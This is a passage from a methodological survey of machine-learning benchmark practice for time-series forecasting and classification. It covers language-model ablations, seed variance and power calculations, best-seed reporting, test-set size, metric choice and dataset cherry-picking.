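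A better test is whether the findings help on new data. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to predict good combinations from a dataset's properties, then used it to choose three for an unemployment dataset outside the benchmark. These combinations had MSEs of 0.0950, 0.0897 and 0.1310, compared with 0.0994 for PatchTST, the best existing model. Two beat PatchTST, but a user would not have known in advance that the third would do worse.

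The benchmark tunes architectural settings such as width and depth but mostly uses one learning rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that this isolates the effect of the architecture, although one learning rate may not suit every module.

### Removing the language model

From 2023, several groups built forecasters around large language models. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three of these forecasters: Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. They either removed the language model or replaced it with one attention layer or one Transformer block, then trained the remaining parts as before.

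Across 13 datasets and two metrics, at least one of three reduced versions beat the full Time-LLM in all 26 cases, the full CALF in 22 and the full OneFitsAll in 19. If all four versions of a model were equally good, the best of the three reduced versions would beat the full model in about 19.5 of 26 cases, so the result for OneFitsAll is no better than chance. Compared alone with the full OneFitsAll, the version without a language model won 13 cases, lost 11 and tied two.

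The settings were also unequal, but they favored the reduced versions, whereas unequal settings usually favor the full model. Tan and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters for the full models but changed the learning rate or batch size of some reduced versions because they were smaller. Their Time-LLM runs had a higher MSE than the published figures on all eight datasets that have them. On influenza, for example, they got 2.017 instead of 1.435. The published MSE is lower than that of the best reduced version on six of the eight, so the reduced versions may have won every comparison with Time-LLM partly because it was poorly reproduced.

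The evidence from CALF is stronger. On the ETT sets, Weather, Traffic and Electricity, the new runs were within 0.004 of the published MSEs, and removing the language model changed the MSEs by at most 0.006. The reduced version had about 8 million parameters instead of 180 million, so even if the language model helps a little, the improvement is very small for the number of parameters it adds.

Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones tests the value of pretraining on text separately from the architecture. Tan and colleagues did this with CALF and trained both versions on the forecasting data. The randomly initialized version had the lower error in 9 of 16 comparisons. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) also found that random weights did about as well as pretrained ones, or better, in the forecasters Time-LLM and S2IP.

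Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind TFB, gave the main reply in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They argued that earlier tests were too small and mostly used models trained on one dataset at a time. They built forecasters on GPT-2, an early language model, trained them on 55 datasets together, and tested them on ten of those datasets and seven new ones. In one design, GPT-2 stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change during training. The table shows some of this design's MSEs, averaged over four horizons.

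| Dataset | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | No GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |
| ETTm1 | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.328 |
| Traffic | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Electricity | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.240 |
| Exchange | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| NASDAQ (new) | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |

On ETTh1, the language model seems to lower the error by 0.024 compared with random weights but raise it by 0.009 compared with deletion. A frozen random network scrambles its input and can't be trained not to, so it is a poor substitute for having no language model. Deletion is also a flawed comparison here because it leaves only small input and output layers to learn from 55 datasets, and probably also removes the text prompts that describe each dataset. On Exchange, the language model roughly matches persistence (repeating the last value), whose published errors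 average 0.344 over the same horizons, even though the gain from the language model looks large there too.

The fairest comparison is in the other design, where all of GPT-2's weights are trained. The pretrained and randomly initialized versions have the same size and inputs, and the pretrained one had the lower MSE on 12 of 17 datasets. This is some evidence that pretraining on text helps when the data are varied. However, both versions followed the same training procedure, and a network that starts from random weights may need a higher learning rate or more updates.

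*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) still finds little evidence that the language component contributes, while *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. The latter also points out that if the encoder, normalisation, preprocessing or tuning budget changes when the language model is removed, the ablation evaluates a different system. When models are trained on one small benchmark at a time, the case for a language model remains weak. Even in the experiments by Qiu, Tong and colleagues, deleting it gave better results on four of the ten familiar datasets.

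### Whether whole-model contests are enough

Moretti and colleagues also respond to the view that component analysis is unnecessary if the comparison of complete models is fair. Supporters of this view can cite the contests in image recognition and protein folding, as well as the M competitions in forecasting, which helped show the value of training one network on many series. Contests also avoid arguments about where one component ends and the next begins.

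Moretti and colleagues reply that a ranking of complete models does not show which part to keep, so researchers may copy a component that contributed nothing. The iTransformer test suggests this could easily happen. Better datasets and equal tuning would not solve the problem, because a fairly tuned model can still lead because of its covariates. When components cannot be completely separated, Moretti and colleagues recommend stating how the models differ and adding baselines that test the likely causes of the lead.

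Their argument is convincing for papers that claim to have found a better component. It is a weaker objection to using contests to choose a forecasting method, since a user may not care why the best one works. But the organisers of the successful contests kept the test answers from the entrants, a safeguard that the usual forecasting table lacks. Everyone who works on ETT already has the test data, so a lead there is weaker evidence even about the complete model.

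## Random seeds and small datasets

Many ablations show gaps of a few thousandths, but on a small dataset two runs of the same network with different seeds can easily differ by more than that.

### Four sources of chance

A model's reported error depends on chance in at least four ways.

| Source | What could have turned out differently | Do repeated seeds show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Initial weights, order of the data | Yes |
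| Hyperparameter search | Which configurations the search tried and which one won | Only if the researcher repeats the search |
| Split | Which series or hours went into the training set | Only if the researcher redraws the split |
| Finite test set | Which cases the test set happens to contain | No |

If the four are independent, the average over k seeds has the variance

Var = σ²(run)/k + σ²(search) + σ²(split) + σ²(test)

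and more seeds shrink only the first term. Suppose (with invented numbers) that σ(run) is 0.006 and the other three together have a standard deviation of 0.010. One run then has a total standard deviation of 0.0117, and the average of ten has 0.0102. A paper that reported the ten runs would give a standard error of 0.002, about a fifth of the real uncertainty. In a comparison the last two terms partly cancel, because both models have the same split and the same test windows. They cancel completely only if the split and the test period suit both models equally well.

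The search term is easy to overlook. In the earlier example of 20 configurations whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest error has a standard deviation of about 0.005 across repeated searches. Running the winning configuration with five seeds does not measure this variation.

Running several seeds also may not capture the variation from every stage of training. Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng (2026), in *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting*, add a small module that corrects an existing forecaster while it is in use. They ran ten seeds in each of 168 settings, and the largest standard deviation was 0.0130. But every run started from the same trained forecasters, so these figures leave out the variation from training the forecasters.

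In *Accounting for variance in machine learning benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues analysed data sampling, initial weights and hyperparameter choices as separate sources of variation. Zhan, Hu and colleagues cite this paper in *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026).

### How much errors vary between seeds

*Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2025) proposes EntroPE, a Transformer that starts a new segment wherever the next value is hard to predict. The table shows its average MSE and standard deviation across five training seeds, with fixed settings and a lookback window of 96 steps.

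| Horizon | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.385 ± 0.004 | 0.333 ± 0.005 | 0.344 ± 0.006 | 0.172 ± 0.001 |
| 192 | 0.430 ± 0.001 | 0.409 ± 0.007 | 0.384 ± 0.003 | 0.217 ± 0.000 |
| 336 | 0.460 ± 0.004 | 0.405 ± 0.004 | 0.413 ± 0.007 | 0.273 ± 0.001 |
| 720 | 0.468 ± 0.013 | 0.442 ± 0.012 | 0.473 ± 0.006 | 0.346 ± 0.001 |

The standard deviation of 0.013 on ETTh1 at horizon 720 is larger than many published gaps between models, but it is a rough estimate. If errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation from five runs is compatible with a true value between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate, or 0.008 to 0.037 here. With three runs, the range is 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

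Many papers average over the four horizons first, which makes the results look more stable. The researcher trains a separate network for each horizon, so lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. For ETTh1, independent runs would give the average a standard deviation of

√(0.004² + 0.001² + 0.004² + 0.013²) / 4 = 0.0036

which agrees with the 0.004 that Abeywickrama and colleagues found for the average in their main comparison, using three seeds and other settings. A reader who sees only ± 0.004 would not guess that horizon 720 varies three times as much.

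*Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over the four horizons for several models with a lookback window of 320. Its method, TimeFT, divides a series by frequency before passing it to PatchTST. On ETTh1, the MSE is 0.417 ± 0.006 for TimeFT, 0.412 ± 0.005 for TimeMosaic (a Transformer with segments of varying length), 0.424 ± 0.008 for EntroPE and 0.489 ± 0.009 for PhaseFormer. PhaseFormer is clearly worse than the rest, but the order of the other three is uncertain.

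The same two papers also show variation that repeating runs with different seeds doesn't measure. In the main comparison by Abeywickrama and colleagues, EntroPE beats TimeMosaic on ETTh1, at 0.427 ± 0.004 against 0.437 ± 0.004. In the runs by Tian and colleagues, TimeMosaic beats EntroPE by 0.012. The difference between the two models changed by 0.022, several times any of these standard deviations, presumably because the lookback window and other settings changed. Settings also matter within the first paper, where EntroPE averages 0.436 on ETTh1 with the fixed settings of the five-seed test and 0.427 with settings chosen for each horizon on validation data. That difference of 0.009 is nearly as large as EntroPE's 0.010 lead over TimeMosaic, which ran with its authors' settings.

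Ablations often rest on a single run even when the main comparison does not. In EntroPE's component ablation, which used one seed, replacing the variable-length segments with one-step segments raised the MSE from 0.355 to 0.428 on ETTh2 at horizon 336, and from 0.439 to 0.460 on ETTh1 at horizon 720. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. If the five-seed figures apply to these settings, that is about 0.006 for ETTh2 and 0.018 for ETTh1. The increase on ETTh2 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the increase on ETTh1 could easily be.

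### Confidence intervals and the number of seeds

For n runs with average ē and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the model's expected error is

ē ± t · s/√n

where t depends on n and is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For EntroPE on ETTh1 at horizon 720, this gives 0.468 ± 0.016, or 0.452 to 0.484. For the gap between two models with n runs each, the interval is

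(ē₁ − ē₂) ± t · √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

with t based on roughly 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The table applies this to the gap of 0.005 between TimeFT and TimeMosaic. The published table does not give the number of seeds, so several possibilities are shown.

| Seeds per model | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.0075 to 0.0175 |
| 5 | −0.0031 to 0.0131 |
| 10 | −0.0002 to 0.0102 |
| 23 | 0.0017 to 0.0083 |

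Even ten seeds would not quite exclude a gap of zero.

A researcher can work out beforehand how many seeds a comparison needs. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap that really exists. If both models have standard deviation σ, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ = 2.80 · σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

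n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

With σ = 0.006 and δ = 0.005, this comes to 22.6, or 23 runs per model.

| Standard deviation between seeds | True gap 0.003 | True gap 0.005 | True gap 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | under 5 | under 5 | under 5 |
| 0.004 | 28 | 11 | under 5 |
| 0.006 | 63 | 23 | 6 |
| 0.013 | 295 | 107 | 27 |

The formula assumes σ is known, so it underestimates the required number of runs by about one. For very small n, it underestimates by too much to be usable.

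Papers commonly use three seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.006 and the true gap between two models is 0.005, a significance test with three seeds per model would detect the gap less than 20% of the time. The worse model would have the better average in about 15% of comparisons, and in 28% if each model were run only once. A non-significant result from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

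Small datasets need the most seeds, but their runs are the shortest. On a GeForce RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card, Tian and colleagues measured training times of 81 seconds per epoch on ETTh1 and 3,629 seconds on Traffic. At ten epochs per run, training each of two such models 23 times at one horizon would take about ten hours on ETTh1 and 19 days on Traffic. Using 23 seeds is therefore feasible on ETTh1, at least for the comparison behind the paper's main claim.

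Giving both models the same seed numbers makes the comparison more precise only if their errors rise and fall together across seeds. If each model's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation r, the variance of their difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − r). Two networks with differently shaped layers get unrelated initial weights from the same seed, so r is probably close to zero. It may be higher in an ablation that changes only the loss function. The researcher should fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding runs until the 95% confidence interval excludes zero produces false positives more than 5% of the time.

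### Reporting the best seed

Some papers run several seeds and report the lowest test error. By the same formula as for a hyperparameter search, the lowest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. For EntroPE on ETTh1 at horizon 720, reporting the lowest of five runs would reduce the reported error from 0.468 to about 0.453 without any change to the model.

Suppose two models are equally good, and a paper reports the lowest error from five runs of the first and the error from a single run of the second. All six errors come from the same distribution, so the first model looks better 5/6 of the time, or about 83%. If the paper instead compares the first model's best run with the second model's true average, the first model looks better unless all five of its runs have above-average error. For a symmetric distribution, it looks better 31 times out of 32.

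The bias is larger when the researcher picks the best seed separately for each horizon. With the standard deviations above, this would lower EntroPE's four-horizon average on ETTh1 by 0.0064, while picking the one seed with the best average would lower it by about 0.004.

Abeywickrama and colleagues label an earlier comparison in their paper as best-seed results, and choosing the best seed had only a small effect there. EntroPE's average on ETTm1 was 0.378 with the best seed and 0.379 in the later three-seed comparison. Another experiment puts EntroPE's segments and decoder into PatchTST and reports a 19% improvement on ETTh1, from 0.516 to 0.416. Its results on ETTm1 and ETTm2 match the best-seed ones exactly, so it probably uses the same runs. In the three-seed comparison, the improvement on ETTh1 is 7%, with MSEs of 0.461 for PatchTST and 0.427 for EntroPE. The improvement is smaller mostly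 because PatchTST's MSE is 0.461 instead of 0.516, so the choice of seed is at most a small part of the explanation.

Choosing the seed by validation error is legitimate as long as every model gets the same number of runs. The choice is then part of the training procedure, and a user could do the same.

Averaging the predictions of several seeds is also legitimate but creates its own imbalance. Dempster, Petitjean and Webb (2019), in *ROCKET*, cite earlier findings that single convolutional networks vary widely in accuracy on the UCR archive, which motivated classifiers such as InceptionTime, an ensemble of five networks. For squared error, the expected error of an average of k networks is

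E(k) = B + V/k

where V is the variance of the predictions between seeds and B is everything else. Five networks remove 80% of V, whatever their architecture. A proposed ensemble of five should therefore face a baseline that also averages five networks.

### When a single run is far off

Zhan and colleagues measured how misleading one run can be when training data are scarce. They used six regression datasets and small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. For each training size from 10 to 2,000 examples, they drew 50 training sets, trained a network on each, and tested every network on the same held-out 30% of the data. They scored the predicted probability distributions with CRPS, where lower is better.

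The largest errors typically came from networks that predict both a value and its variance. On Kin8nm, a dataset of robot movements, with 500 training examples, only 14.0% of single runs came within 10% of the average over all 50 runs, and the typical error of a single run was 40.4% of that average. On Seoul Bike, a bicycle-hire dataset, with 100 examples, only 5.9% of runs came that close, and the typical error was 93.6%. One method outside this group, Bayes by Backprop, had a more extreme result. It learns a probability distribution for each weight, and its typical error was 560.5% on a protein dataset with 200 examples because its training occasionally diverged.

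Variance did not fall steadily as the training set grew. On Kin8nm it peaked at 500 training examples, and the peak stayed there when Zhan and colleagues used only 20 or 30 repetitions. Monte Carlo dropout was far more stable, with a typical single-run error below 10% at every training size on Kin8nm. Replacing the loss function of the unstable networks mostly removed the peaks, and no peaks appeared in additional classification experiments.

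The 14% figure combines two sources of chance, because each repetition had a new training set as well as new initial weights. It is not an estimate of seed variation in forecasting, both for this reason and because the usual forecasting networks do not predict a variance. Forecasting errors on a fixed training set probably vary much less. As in those repetitions, though, the spread in forecasting depends heavily on the method and the training size, and a single run does not show it.

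### Twenty test series

The finite test set matters most in classification. BeetleFly, a UCR dataset of insect outlines, has 20 test series, so each one is worth five percentage points. For a classifier with accuracy p on n independent test series, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% is tested on 20 series, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about eight percentage points. A classifier that gets 17 of the 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 64% to 95%. Fifty test series would reduce the standard error to about five points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,275.

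Running more seeds does not reduce the uncertainty from a small test set. If ten runs all misclassify the same three of 20 test series, each has an accuracy of 85% and the standard deviation between seeds is zero, but the standard error from the test set is still eight percentage points. Deterministic methods such as nearest neighbour always have a seed deviation of zero, but this does not measure how well they would do on other beetles and flies.

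Comparing two classifiers on the same series removes some of the noise, since only the series on which they disagree affect the difference. If the classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. A split of five to nil has a two-sided probability of 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25%, and six to nil has 3.1%. So on BeetleFly alone, one classifier has to be right on at least six series that the other gets wrong for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and no realistic improvement would produce that lead of 30 points.

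### Overlapping forecast windows

Forecasting test sets look much larger than they are because their windows overlap. At a horizon of 336 hours, ETTh2 has 2,545 test windows, but its test period of 2,880 hours is only 8.6 times as long as the horizon.

The number of independent windows that would give an equally precise average is

N(eff) = N / [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/N) · ρₖ]

where N is the number of windows and ρₖ is the correlation between the errors of two windows k hours apart. Two windows k hours apart share a fraction 1 − k/H of their target hours. If the correlation of their errors equals that fraction, the bracket is close to H, and N(eff) ≈ N/H. This gives 7.6 for ETTh2 at horizon 336, 29 at horizon 96 and 3 at horizon 720. If hard periods last longer than one horizon, the effective number is lower still.

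In the earlier experiment with incomplete test batches, dropping the last 113 windows of ETTh2 put PatchTST ahead of FEDformer. The targets of those windows span 448 hours, so the ranking depended on less than three weeks of unusual data. Repeating both models with a hundred seeds would have confirmed FEDformer's lead on the full test set, but would not have shown that the lead came from those weeks.

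A simple check is to cut the test period into eight blocks of 336 hours, forecast each block once and compute the difference between the two models' errors in each. The 95% interval for the average difference is

d̄ ± 2.36 · s_d/√8

where s_d is the standard deviation of the eight differences. This assumes that neighbouring blocks are independent, which is optimistic, but it is much closer to the truth than treating 2,545 windows as separate tests. The researcher can average each block's error over seeds first, so that the interval mainly reflects variation between periods.

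The standard ETT split leaves 3,020 hours unused, which is enough for a second test period as long as the first. A lead that appears in both periods is better evidence than a lead that varies little across random seeds but was measured in only one.

### Resampled splits

In classification, researchers can redraw the train-test split itself. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) describes two large comparisons on the UCR archive that did this. The first, the 2017 "bake off", resampled each of 85 datasets 100 times and averaged the test accuracy. For the second, Middlehurst and colleagues resampled each of 112 datasets 30 times, which they found enough to stop small changes in accuracy from influencing the ranks. Each resample keeps the original training and test set sizes and class proportions.

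Gay and Lemaire (2019), in *Should we Reload Time Series Classification Performance Evaluation?*, argue against relying on a single train/test split. One classifier may beat another only because of the particular split, and statistical tests on single-split accuracies don't fix this, since another split could have produced different ranks. They give convincing examples from two datasets. In DiatomSizeReduction, the first class has one training series and 33 test series, so a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on that class depends heavily on which series is in the training set. In SonyAIBORobotSurface1, the first class makes up 30% of the 20 training series but 57% of the 601 test series.

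The main objection to resampling is that it gives up exact reproducibility, which was the curators' reason for fixing the archive's split. Dau and colleagues concede that this would matter less if everyone shared code, which was not always normal when the archive began. The procedure of Middlehurst and colleagues largely answers the objection, because each resample's number is also its random seed and others can therefore recreate it. Resample 0 is the archive's original split, so a researcher can check an implementation on it and use all 30 resamples for the comparison.

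Gay and Lemaire also criticise resampling that keeps very small training sets, and ask why researchers do not use ten-fold cross-validation. On DiatomSizeReduction, that would mean training on about 290 of the 322 series instead of 16. The result would be more stable, but it would not show whether a method that works with 290 labelled series also works with 16. Keeping the original training set size seems right when the claim is about small datasets.

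Thirty resamples of BeetleFly do not provide 600 independent test cases, because the dataset has only 40 series and each appears in about half of the test sets. At 85% accuracy, 40 series give a standard error of nearly six percentage points, and further resampling cannot reduce it much. Random resampling can also mix groups that were deliberately kept apart, such as the bottle types in EthanolLevel. Swelam and colleagues consider the UCR archive reasonable for comparing algorithms despite the dependent test sets in their audit, but they call for splits that match how people would use the classifier. When the person or object behind each series is known, researchers should resample whole people or objects rather than individual series.

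### Larger datasets

On larger datasets, seed variation is often small enough to ignore. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' three-seed comparison on Weather, EntroPE had an average MSE of 0.247, and HDMixer, a network of fully connected layers, had 0.256. EntroPE's standard deviation was at most 0.001 at every horizon, and HDMixer also varied by no more than 0.001, so one run of each would almost certainly have given the same order. On Electricity, none of the five models tested with repeated runs varied by more than 0.001.

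Results can also vary widely between seeds on larger datasets. On Solar, HDMixer's standard deviation was 0.011, while those of the other four models were 0.003 or less. Tian and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.005 on Weather, including for EntroPE and TimeMosaic, which were more stable in the other paper. Their set-up differs, so a researcher cannot safely assume that the spread from someone else's experiment will apply to their own. Three to five pilot runs of each model at the longest horizon will usually reveal a large spread if there is one, and the power formula then gives a rough number of seeds for the main comparison.

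Low variation across seeds also does not show how well a model forecasts outside the test period. The Weather dataset covers 2020 and is split chronologically, so its 10,540 ten-minute test steps span the 73 days from about 20 October to the end of December. Errors on this test set do not show how well a model forecasts spring or summer, even if they are identical for every seed.

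## Metrics, dataset selection and significance tests

After the runs finish, the researcher still has to choose which metric, averaging method and datasets to report. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first, even though the forecasts stay the same.

### What MSE, MAE and MASE measure

Like most papers on these benchmarks, *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) averages MSE and MAE over all test windows, future steps and series, and computes both on standardised data. The weight of each series then depends on its variance:

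MSE (standardised) = (1/C) · Σ_c MSE_c / σ_c²

where C is the number of series, MSE_c is the error of series c in its original units, and σ_c is its standard deviation in the training period. An error of 1 in a series with σ = 1 therefore counts as much as an error of 10 in a series with σ = 10. This is reasonable for ETT, where oil temperature and electrical load have no common unit. It also gives the number a rough meaning, because always predicting the training mean scores about 1 if the test period resembles the training period.

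The choice of scale can still decide a ranking. In the BasicTS+ benchmark paper, *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed several metrics for the same models on ETTh1. WAPE is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values, and MAPE is the average absolute percentage error.

| Metric | FEDformer | Crossformer | PatchTST |
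|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, standardised | 0.467 | 0.461 | 0.432 |
| MAE, standardised | 0.460 | 0.456 | 0.426 |
| MAE, original units | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| WAPE | 36.89% | 39.44% | 34.49% |
| MAPE | 68.92% | 64.96% | 64.38% |

Crossformer beats FEDformer on three of the five metrics and loses on the other two. PatchTST leads on all five, so its lead is much less likely to depend on the choice of metric.

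Shao and colleagues and *Dualformer* (2026) both warn that standardised errors look deceptively low. This alone does not affect a comparison between models, because rescaling a single series changes every model's error on it by the same factor. Scaling can change the ranking when errors are averaged across series, because it changes how much weight each series gets. In original units, the series with the largest values dominate the average.

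The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the main metric in the M4 preprocessing experiments, has the formula

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) · Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)| ]

where the sum runs from t = m+1 to T, the last training step. The denominator is the average training error of persistence if m = 1, and of the seasonal naive forecast if m is the cycle length. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) explains that such division makes errors comparable between series with different units, but breaks down when the denominator is close to zero. A sensor that hardly moved during training could dominate the average.

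A model can have a MASE above 1 and still beat persistence at the same horizon, because the denominator with m = 1 is a one-step error and forecasts further ahead are harder. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, persistence has a MASE of about 6.6 when averaged over 96 steps. Within one series, MASE ranks models in the same order as MAE, so it makes a difference only when the researcher averages over several series.

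Accuracy can mislead in classification when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 heartbeats are normal, a classifier that labels every heartbeat normal has an accuracy of 90%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, is 50%. Dau and colleagues consider accuracy and balanced accuracy enough for assessing predictions across a varied archive.

### Training on one metric and reporting another

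The best forecast under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, while the best under absolute error is their median. If the next value will be 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, the best forecast is 3 under squared error and 0 under absolute error.

| Forecast | Expected MSE | Expected MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (mean) | 21 | 4.2 |
| 0 (median) | 30 | 3.0 |

Two networks could both have learned these probabilities perfectly and still differ by about 30% on either metric, purely because one trained on MSE and the other on MAE.

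*CMamba* (2024) trained its proposed network with an MAE loss but took most of its baseline results from the iTransformer paper, where the models were trained with MSE. In CMamba's own test, switching the loss from MSE to MAE improved 37 of 40 results. Its ablation table, which also suggests how much the loss matters, compares iTransformer with a version of CMamba that lacks two of its new components, one that combines series and one that mixes them during training.

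| Dataset and metric | CMamba without the two components | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, MSE | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| Electricity, MAE | 0.268 | 0.270 |
| Traffic, MSE | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Traffic, MAE | 0.264 | 0.282 |

The reduced network has a higher MSE but a lower MAE than iTransformer on both datasets, as expected from the difference in loss. On Traffic, the full CMamba has an MAE of 0.265, so the two components contributed nothing to its lead over iTransformer on that metric, though they lowered its MSE to 0.444. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to train every model on the same loss. If the loss is part of the proposed method, the baselines should have it as an option.

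Methods with similar accuracy often rank differently on MSE and MAE. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto illustrate current practice with a table of three unnamed methods from 2025, in which method A has a lower MSE than method B at all four horizons on ETTm1, but B has a lower MAE at all four. *QuitoBench* (2026) compared the two metrics over 232,200 forecasting instances. The overall rankings were very similar, with Crossformer first on both, but the model with the lowest MSE also had the lowest MAE in only 54.4% of the instances. The choice of metric therefore matters more for a claim about one dataset at one horizon than for a claim about the average over many series.

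Both metrics can also fail to measure what a user cares about. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) predicted how many more operating cycles simulated jet engines would last. On one dataset, normalising the inputs lowered the root mean squared error of a decision-tree model for all ten seeds. But NASA's score for this task, which penalises early and late predictions differently, got worse for eight of the ten. Researchers who know how harmful each kind of error is should report a metric that reflects this, and use it to choose every model's settings.

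### How averaging picks the winner

Brigato and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same hyperparameter search on 14 datasets and found that their average ranks were nearly equal. Their average MSEs were quite different, with iTransformer lowest at 0.570 and TimeXer next at 0.712.

Most of that lead comes from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings on which iTransformer did far better than the other models. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.483 and 0.486, so the lead shrinks from 0.142 to 0.003. Even this is doubtful, because TimeXer trained badly at least once on a dataset of benzene measurements. If all its runs there had matched the best one, TimeXer would be slightly ahead.

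Removing one forecast horizon at a time produces three different winners. The table shows the average MSE without MotorImagery, recalculated from the full results. It omits TimeMixer because a failed run on Exchange makes its average meaningless. The published table repeats the Weather errors for Electricity at horizon 192, so the recalculation uses the values implied by the dataset averages.

| Horizons averaged | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer | Winner |
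|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 0.486 | iTransformer |
| Without 96 | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.517 | 0.515 | TimeXer |
| Without 192 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 0.503 | 0.506 | iTransformer |
| Without 336 | 0.460 | 0.496 | 0.474 | 0.476 | DLinear |
| Without 720 | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.439 | 0.447 | iTransformer |

DLinear has the best average over the 13 datasets only because of its result on Exchange at horizon 720, where its MSE is 0.568 and the other models' are all above 1.4. Without that result, iTransformer would lead again. That test period holds only two non-overlapping 720-day targets, so which model ranks first depends on two stretches of exchange rates.

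Grouping datasets can have a similar effect. According to Brigato and colleagues, averaging the four ETT datasets into one raises iTransformer's reported win rate from 33.3% to 71.4%, because up to four losses then count as one. A reasonable argument for grouping them is that ETTh1 and ETTm1 are recordings of one transformer at two sampling rates, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 are recordings of another, so counting all four separately gives two transformers the weight of four datasets. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the results.

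Brigato and colleagues prefer average ranks because they keep one dataset from dominating. But a rank treats a lead of 0.0004 the same as a lead of 2. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's large advantage may be real and valuable to someone who works with brain recordings, and an average rank almost hides it. A table with every dataset and horizon shows both the typical difference and the exceptions.

### Choosing the datasets

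Dau and colleagues invented a worthless method, First Quarter Truncation, to show how much the choice of datasets can affect a comparison. It discards the first 25% of every series and then applies nearest-neighbour classification with Euclidean distance. In a mock paper excerpt, they compared it with the same classifier on the full series and reported results for 20 UCR datasets, all of which favoured truncation. On CBF, it reduced the error rate from 0.148 to 0.080.

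All the numbers were real, but on the full archive of 85 datasets, truncation won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, counting only improvements of at least one percentage point as wins. The losses were generally larger than the wins, and on MedicalImages accuracy fell by 23 points. A significance test would not have revealed that the 20 datasets were chosen for their results. If two methods are equally good, the probability that one of them wins on all 20 datasets is 2/2²⁰, or about two in a million, but this calculation is valid only if the datasets were chosen without looking at the results.

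In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can favor a forecasting method. They ran 13 methods, from seasonal naive to Informer, on 13 datasets and ranked them by a symmetric percentage error. They then looked for the subset of datasets that made each method look best.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
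|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | 31% | 77% |

Roque and colleagues report that papers typically use three to six datasets. If the datasets were chosen favorably, Informer could rank first in a comparison on as many as five, and TCN in one on as many as six, although both models' ranks ranged from first to last across the whole collection.

These percentages show what selection could achieve, not how often it happens. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method counts as a possible winner if it ranks first on even one of these sets. A researcher who picked four datasets at random would be much less likely to find a favourable set. But researchers can also choose datasets by their results without intending to, for example by developing a model on ETT and dropping a dataset because "the model was not designed for it".

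Dau and colleagues accept testing on a subset of datasets if the researcher gives a reason unrelated to accuracy. They cite, for example, a paper that tested a slow algorithm on 17 datasets because those had relatively few series. They consider the claim that a method works well in some domains useful only if users can tell in advance which domains those are. To check this, a researcher can estimate the gain over the baseline on each training set, for instance by cross-validation, and plot it against the gain on the test set. If the two agree, users can predict where the method will help.

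### Tests across datasets

Three tests are common for comparing models over several datasets.

The sign test counts wins. If two models are equally good and the datasets are independent, each has a probability of ½ of winning on any dataset. The two-sided p-value for w wins out of n, where w is more than half, is

p = 2 · Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed from k = w to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k datasets from n. The test ignores the size of each win.

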